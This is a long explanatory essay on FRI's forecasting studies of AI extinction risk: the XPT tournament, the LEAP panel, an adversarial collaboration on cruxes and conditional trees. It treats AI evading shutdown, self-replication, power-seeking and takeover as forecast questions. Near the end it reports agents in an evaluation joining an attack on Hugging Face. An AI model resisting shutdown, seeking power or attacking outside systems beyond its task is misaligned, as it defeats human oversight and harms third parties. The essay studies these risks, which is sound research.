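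Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, concluded that bad incentives weren't to blame. Most of the money was for things FRI could check, and at such low probabilities there was little to gain from misstating a forecast. He also thought the participants were competent. When there was a clear historical record, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both groups used it and gave similar answers, but they disagreed about events without precedent.

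He suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, were meeting the arguments about AI extinction for the first time and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on dozens of other questions. McCluskey's account fits this. Sceptics reminded him that technologies such as the internet had added less to economic growth than people predicted. McCluskey believed that general-purpose AI had gone from matching under 1% of human thinking to about 10% in a decade, but he could not measure this or find evidence for it that would convince anyone else.

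The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so later events might have supplied the evidence Alexander lacked. Over the following year or so, the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. He guessed that a similar rise would take the superforecasters to about 5%. But when FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their old forecasts. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real and strong.

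Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He had always thought people could reasonably disagree with experts who had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, but neither applied here. He joked that he was following the tournament's example, since each group had seen the other's forecasts and not changed its mind.

Participants gave more practical reasons in the comments on FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and usually got feedback more than a week later, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He thought teams of three to five people would have held his interest better. Another had often changed his mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. A third wondered whether strong team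 identities had made people stubborn. These complaints all suggest that a better-designed debate would have produced more agreement, but FRI's later adversarial collaboration is evidence against that. Karger reported that its participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, understood one another well and still hardly converged.

Attrition may also have mattered. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risks with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more inclined than other experts to take those risks seriously. If so, the tournament's experts started further from the superforecasters than a representative group would have, and were harder to persuade. One participant thought attrition had contributed but that other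 reasons were stronger.

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of research, assessed FRI's working paper. Its staff later had the AI model Claude compare the working paper with the published version and the evaluators' suggestions. Claude found that the evaluators may have prompted some changes, but that the published version had not adopted several of their larger suggestions, such as more statistical measures and tests. Their absence affects how precisely the medians can be read, though it probably doesn't threaten the main result. A commenter calculated 95% confidence intervals for each group's median estimate of total extinction risk. The upper end was twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for experts. If each median is the geometric midpoint of its interval, the experts' estimate would still be about two and a half times the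 superforecasters' even at the closest ends of the two intervals.

None of these explanations shows which step the groups disagreed on, and the tournament's questions couldn't show it either. After four months of debate, FRI had collected many arguments but no probabilities for the steps they concerned. Alexander tried to reconstruct the superforecasters' reasoning as three steps, in which human-level AI arrives by 2100, wants to kill everyone, and succeeds. For the first step, he could use a tournament question that left it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom to say when AGI exists, and both groups thought this fairly likely to happen by 2100. The XPT had no question about when AI would far surpass humans, so he turned to Metaculus and guessed from there. He thought an 80% chance of AGI and a 50% chance of superintelligence after it might explain the superforecasters' low figure for catastrophe,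 even if they weren't especially optimistic about making AI safe. His reconstruction may be right, but it relies on another group's forecasts.

### The first questions to resolve

FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. (McCluskey counts 59 questions in total, presumably by treating a question with several deadlines as one.) The resolved questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four of the AI questions.

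| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are far from independent, because unexpectedly fast improvement in language models would produce all of them. Counted as one surprise, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which is enough to turn an even bet on which group understands the pace of AI into odds of roughly 70 to 30 for the experts. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give a factor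 of about 65.

Alexander had already noticed two similar cases. In 2022 the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. According to a leak, GPT-4 cost $63 million to train. The superforecasters also expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2045. By 2023 Alexander thought the 2030s were more likely.

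A commenter cautioned that sceptical forecasts tend to fail first. If AI does something in 2025, a forecast of 2035 is already shown to be too sceptical, but a forecast that something will happen in 2027 cannot be shown to be too bold until 2027 has passed. The early results therefore reveal more of the superforecasters' errors than the experts'. This would apply less to the benchmark scores, because FRI asked about results at a fixed date.

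Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

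Neither group did especially well. Participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

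FRI divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, which is the most important result for the dispute about catastrophe. People who rejected the experts' 3% because superforecasters are more accurate can no longer cite this tournament, since the superforecasters in it were not more accurate than the experts. The results also give no reason to prefer the experts' figure, because the most accurate participants were no more worried than the rest.

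Results elsewhere give a slightly different impression. A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus had done exceptionally well in Alexander's 2023 forecasting competition, and that both give higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster, though he admitted the sample was tiny. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose respondents were much more worried than most superforecasters. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for 2025 was mostly about right on benchmarks related to AI research and development. People who follow AI closely are more likely both to worry about it and to know its benchmarks, so this shows that worried people can forecast accurately, but hardly that their accuracy supports their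 worry.

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking to FRI's staff. He wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a 5% chance, given in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open math problems, each with a $1 million prize) that year. Some experts told him that the repeated underestimates might be a single error, because advances in AI are so closely linked that forecasters who missed the trend in 2022 would keep missing it in related questions. Those forecasters might do better once the trend slows. Others thought the usual method was at fault. They said that good forecasters, who start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little, have done worse in AI than people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the claim that models improve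 predictably as developers make them larger.

If the method is at fault, the problem also affects many of the low estimates of catastrophe, which likewise start from how rarely such things have happened. If the superforecasters only misjudged the speed of AI progress, they could correct their timelines without changing their views on human survival. The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and experts gave 9%.

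### Agreement about timelines

FRI has since set up a larger and more regular survey, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on the project, describes a plan to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. FRI recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and intends to run the panel for three years. These are not the same experts who took part in the XPT, and many do not specialise in catastrophic risk.

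When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the first results in *Introducing LEAP*, it stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks. But FRI had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario best matched events. Someone who expected 30% of panellists to choose it, and was certain that most would not, would have answered 30% without thinking the scenario had a 30% chance of happening. FRI revised the wording after critics pointed this out. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that FRI's summary of a later wave, on when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting, made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did.

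By spring 2026 the two groups had nearly the same expectations about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave held between 20 April and 11 May. FRI asked whether, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80%. If it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combined with the 80% probability, these years imply about a 40% chance by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters.

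FRI also repeated a question from the previous summer on how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

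Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same wave, they expected the longest task AI could do with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model had already put it at three hours and six minutes.

The next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. That damage threshold is a tenth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and the question doesn't require a system that seeks power. Each group also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on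 safety grounds by 2030.

FRI asked participants to forecast the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. Its summary gives the experts' medians.

| AI catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts give 10% by 2100, below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 with no assumption about speed. Assuming slow progress, they give about the same figure as the XPT's superforecasters did. Specialists seem unlikely to have become less worried while AI was exceeding their forecasts, so the two panels probably contain different kinds of specialist. A larger panel that includes economists and industry researchers will have a smaller share of people who entered the field because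 they feared a catastrophe. Part of the XPT's gap may therefore have depended on which experts FRI recruited, which is a reason for caution about any ratio between "experts" and superforecasters, including the eightfold one.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists in this wave agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Like Carlsmith and his critics, they disagreed about warnings, specifically whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth.

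Agreement about timelines does not appear to have closed the gap on risk. When FRI asked participants after the XPT to assume AGI by 2070, the ratio between the groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 fell only from about nine to six. Good Judgment's panel had likewise raised its figure for Timelines but lowered its figures for the last three premises. LEAP's superforecasters may be doing something similar. They expect AGI as soon as the experts do and serious accidents at least as often, yet 69.8% of them think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

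## The search for events that would move both groups

In April and May 2023, two years before LEAP began, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration in which sceptics and worried specialists looked together for events that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the best event they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They suggested that part of the rest comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

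### Eight weeks of argument

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. It chose the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began its search for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups was bound to be much wider than the XPT's eightfold one.

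For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. A permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive would not count, so the definition is narrower than Carlsmith's.

Participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so Karger's later figure of 50 to 100 hours fits the sceptics better.

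| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% | 53 |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% | 52 |

The ratio between the medians fell by a third, but the ratio between the means hardly changed. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, so a small shift by someone in the middle can move it. The reasons participants gave also suggest that argument had little effect on their estimates. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and these participants would presumably have noticed the reaction without the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their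 estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about how hard it would be to kill the remaining survivors, or to keep them from recovering, therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest comes from disagreement about whether AI would cause a disaster on that scale.

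### Measuring a crux

An event that would alarm someone may still be a poor crux. If they think it has one chance in a thousand of happening, they should expect to learn very little by waiting for it. FRI's first measure, *value of information*, therefore combines how much an event would change a person's mind with the probability that it happens.

In FRI's example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these figures, because the two cases have to average 20%:

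(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% = 15.7%

FRI then calculates how much of Alice's uncertainty the answer should remove. Its results match the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, called entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Alice's entropy, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is now 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 if the answer were yes and fall to 0.1888 if it were no. Weighted by the probabilities of those answers, 35% and 65%, the average is 0.2128. She can expect the answer to remove 0.0045, or about 2% of her uncertainty. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

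The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the project's data and code, includes an example of a crux with no value. Eve, one of the sceptics, put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

Sceptics' estimates are so low that they can't expect them to rise far. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Such a person may be open to persuasion and still find no likely event that would alarm them.

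The second measure, *value of discrimination*, estimates how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms) were the median pair on the question of whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
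|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators find this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined the pair's probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or 21.7 points, which is one point (4.6%) less than now. FRI reports a 5.35% reduction because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which also takes account of the ratio between the two estimates.

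Blake and Yael can expect the gap to shrink only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If Blake agreed with Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. In general, when two people give an event the same probability, they can't expect learning whether it happened to reduce the difference between their estimates in percentage points, because each person's possible future estimates have to average to their present one.

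A good crux is therefore an event that two people expect with different probabilities but would interpret the same way. FRI gives an ideal case in which Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not the growth occurs, their estimates would end up within a percentage point of each other.

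### The strongest cruxes

Participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and forecasts that took about an hour on four questions, three of which had 2030 deadlines. The table gives the median answers to some of the most informative questions, with the expected change in the gap for the middle pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Sceptics: chance | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Change in gap |
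|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% | −2.1% |
| Computing needed for the best results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | −1.4% |
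| XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | −0.6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | +2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | +10.3% |

The first question names ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, but a similar evaluator would also count. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, while the runner-up was best for seven.

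In percentage points, most of the expected convergence on this question comes from a no, because the concerned group would become slightly less worried after years without such a finding. But a yes would reduce the ratio between the groups' estimates more. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, and the ratio would fall from 250 to about 25, compared with about 230 after a no. FRI's measure gives little weight to the effect of a yes because the sceptics give a yes only a 1% chance.

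Some concerned participants thought a yes would show that dangerous systems were arriving sooner. Others thought it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time, and that governments might respond. Carlsmith and Soares had much the same dispute over warning shots. One sceptic, James, thought the abilities might barely count and that discovering them would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

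Participants' answers to conditional questions were sometimes unstable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such events was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one. Their original estimate was 25%, so the same events raised it in one version and lowered it in the other. One concerned participant would have moved to 90% and another to 6%.

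Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Learning whether superforecasters had become more worried would remove 1.15% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 0.43% of the median concerned participant's. Learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried would remove none of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 2.43% of the median concerned participant's. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. A sceptic called Gus said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

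That mistrust explains why the last question in the table would widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the gap will probably grow.

Some common topics of debate were poor cruxes. Six questions would not change the median estimate in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4%, whether the government would require tests before an AI system's release, and whether AI would write five published review articles and five top-ten apps. Explosive growth, defined as world output rising more than 15% in a single year by 2070, was more informative to the concerned group than any question with a 2030 deadline. But it would widen the gap between the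 groups, because some participants took such growth as evidence that people can control powerful systems and others took it as evidence that dangerous ones would follow. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change.

FRI also looked for each participant's own best crux, which at the median would remove 5.3% of a concerned participant's uncertainty and 9.5% of a sceptic's. These figures probably overstate how much people would learn, because the largest of more than 30 rough forecasts is likely to be too high by chance.

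### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed the groups about the next thousand years. It combined three bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the death of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
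| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but they are medians, which need not sum to the median for the whole. The concerned group expects nearly all the danger this century, while the sceptics expect most of it later, as the XPT's superforecasters did.

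The agreement is weaker than the totals suggest, because the groups are worried about different harms. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics 0.02%. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. So almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century must be for outcomes that people would survive and might recover from. No one has a record of accuracy over a thousand years, and participants in both groups stressed how uncertain their long-range forecasts were.

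The groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

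The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. AI might keep failing at some important tasks, as self-driving cars still struggle with unusual situations. Physical skills, which an AI would need to gain control of resources, might take much longer to develop than intellectual ones. People might also develop powerful AI and decide not to deploy it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%. In Carlsmith's terms, the first two reasons mostly lower the probability of Disempowerment, and the third lowers the probability of Incentives. The sceptics could therefore agree with the concerned group about when powerful AI would arrive and still expect humans to stay in charge for centuries.

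### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One is that the groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. FRI asked participants to give the three best arguments on each side, and the concerned group's account of the sceptics' position largely matched the sceptics' own. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants also said they were satisfied with the other group. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion.

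Moderate seems the better description, because the sceptics left out an important argument. The concerned group's first reason for worry, which Soares had also raised against Carlsmith, was that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that this was missing from the sceptics' account of the case for concern. Teshi, a concerned participant, called this way of reasoning "default-failure" and the sceptics' way "default-success". The sceptics could repeat most of the other side's claims without having tried default-failure reasoning.

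The second explanation is that the groups expect different things to happen by 2030. FRI found that each event it tested would explain at most 5% to 10% of the gap. But it did not ask how participants would respond to several events together, such as an evaluator's finding followed by a fatal accident and a weak response from governments. There may also be a better question that nobody thought of.

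Different expectations about the longer term are the third explanation. FRI identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to danger

Most of these four resemble Carlsmith's premises, and their effects multiply. If each contributed equally to the final 167-fold gap, the groups would differ by a factor of only about 3.6 on each, with the same group more pessimistic every time.

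The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, could produce that consistency. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was that humans will go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

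Good Judgment's results only partly fit this explanation. A general distrust of long arguments should lower the probability of every premise, but the panel gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three. A narrower belief, that people usually notice danger and recover from it, fits the panel's forecasts better because it mainly lowers the probabilities of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. If so, the disagreement about worldview and the disagreement about those two premises may be the same.

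The evidence for the fourth explanation is also mostly indirect. FRI drew it from participants' comments and from whom they trusted, and said a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. One commenter on the summary pointed out that a preference for multi-step arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned group reasons that way about other subjects too. Otherwise the group may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. FRI lists this as a question for future research.

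Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions the groups were defending. Nobody has yet built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to history. Someone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen, usually in several steps. This seems right, but a third commenter replied that it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. He thought that failing to persuade people chosen for their good judgement was a strong sign that the case for concern wasn't good enough. He would have felt quite different if the superforecasters had moved to 1% or 2%.

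### Branches in place of premises

FRI's other 2024 study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues), used trees that branch on events people can check sooner than most of Carlsmith's premises. FRI interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk between May 2022 and October 2023.

Each interview began with the person's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change this estimate. The 10% could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. FRI turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria.

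One question is about AI systems taking over administrative decisions by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for instance, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts' average estimate for extinction was 17%. Suppose an expert at 17% gives this event a 20% chance and would double their extinction estimate if it happened.

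| Branch | Probability of the branch | Extinction in that branch | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 34% | 6.8% |
| It doesn't | 80% | 12.75% | 10.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 17% |

The expert can then divide each branch again by a later event, such as developers having to disable an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power. If that event has an even chance of happening on the first branch and would raise the risk there to 44%, the risk must fall to 24% if it doesn't happen. In this example, learning the first answer would remove about 4.9% of the expert's uncertainty.

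The total is a weighted sum of all the branches, whereas Carlsmith's chain counts no risk once a premise fails. A tree therefore includes every route to catastrophe, and adding events doesn't by itself lower the total. But the expert still has to judge the chance of extinction directly at the end of every branch. A tree can show which events would raise that expert's estimate without showing how the catastrophe would happen.

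FRI next asked eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, to estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their minds. It compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions.

| Best questions from the trees | Uncertainty removed | Best platform questions | Uncertainty removed |
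|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | A project to align superhuman AI succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI takes over administrative decisions | 3.55% | A computer passes the Turing test set in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machine intelligence matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
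| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing | 0.13% |

Among questions with answers due in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users pick questions because the answers matter to them and don't try to find indicators of extinction. FRI had also narrowed its own list from 75 questions to 13, and if the filtering favoured informative questions, some of the advantage comes from that step. Even the best question leaves about 94% of a forecaster's uncertainty in place.

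That question combines mass deaths with a failure to respond to them. It is a natural crux for forecasters who expect people to correct their mistakes, because a yes outcome would show directly that people hadn't done so. It may also be more closely related to the Disempowerment premise than a test of AI capabilities would be.

As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. In McCaslin and colleagues' larger comparison of topics, 20% of the questions from the trees concerned harm from AI, compared with 7% of those from the platforms. The samples were small, and every expert was highly concerned while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is unclear whether the difference between the groups came from expertise or from their views of the risk. The method was expensive,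 and FRI suggests that most users conduct shorter interviews and write one or two questions from each.

### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions have until 2030 to resolve. The question of whether AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown can't resolve to no before the end of that year. It could resolve to yes sooner, but only if METR or a similar evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities "in the wild". The question about superforecasters' estimates depends on a survey in 2030.

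The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 provide some evidence on High-Impact Failures, though the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in of this kind does not by itself show all three abilities.

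When such questions do resolve, participants may not change their minds as they predicted. Concerned forecasters often said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

The groups' views could also converge more than their forecasts imply. If participants were asked to suppose that an AI had resisted shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a test result that only technically met the criteria. They would then report very different changes of mind, even if they would react alike to the same real event.
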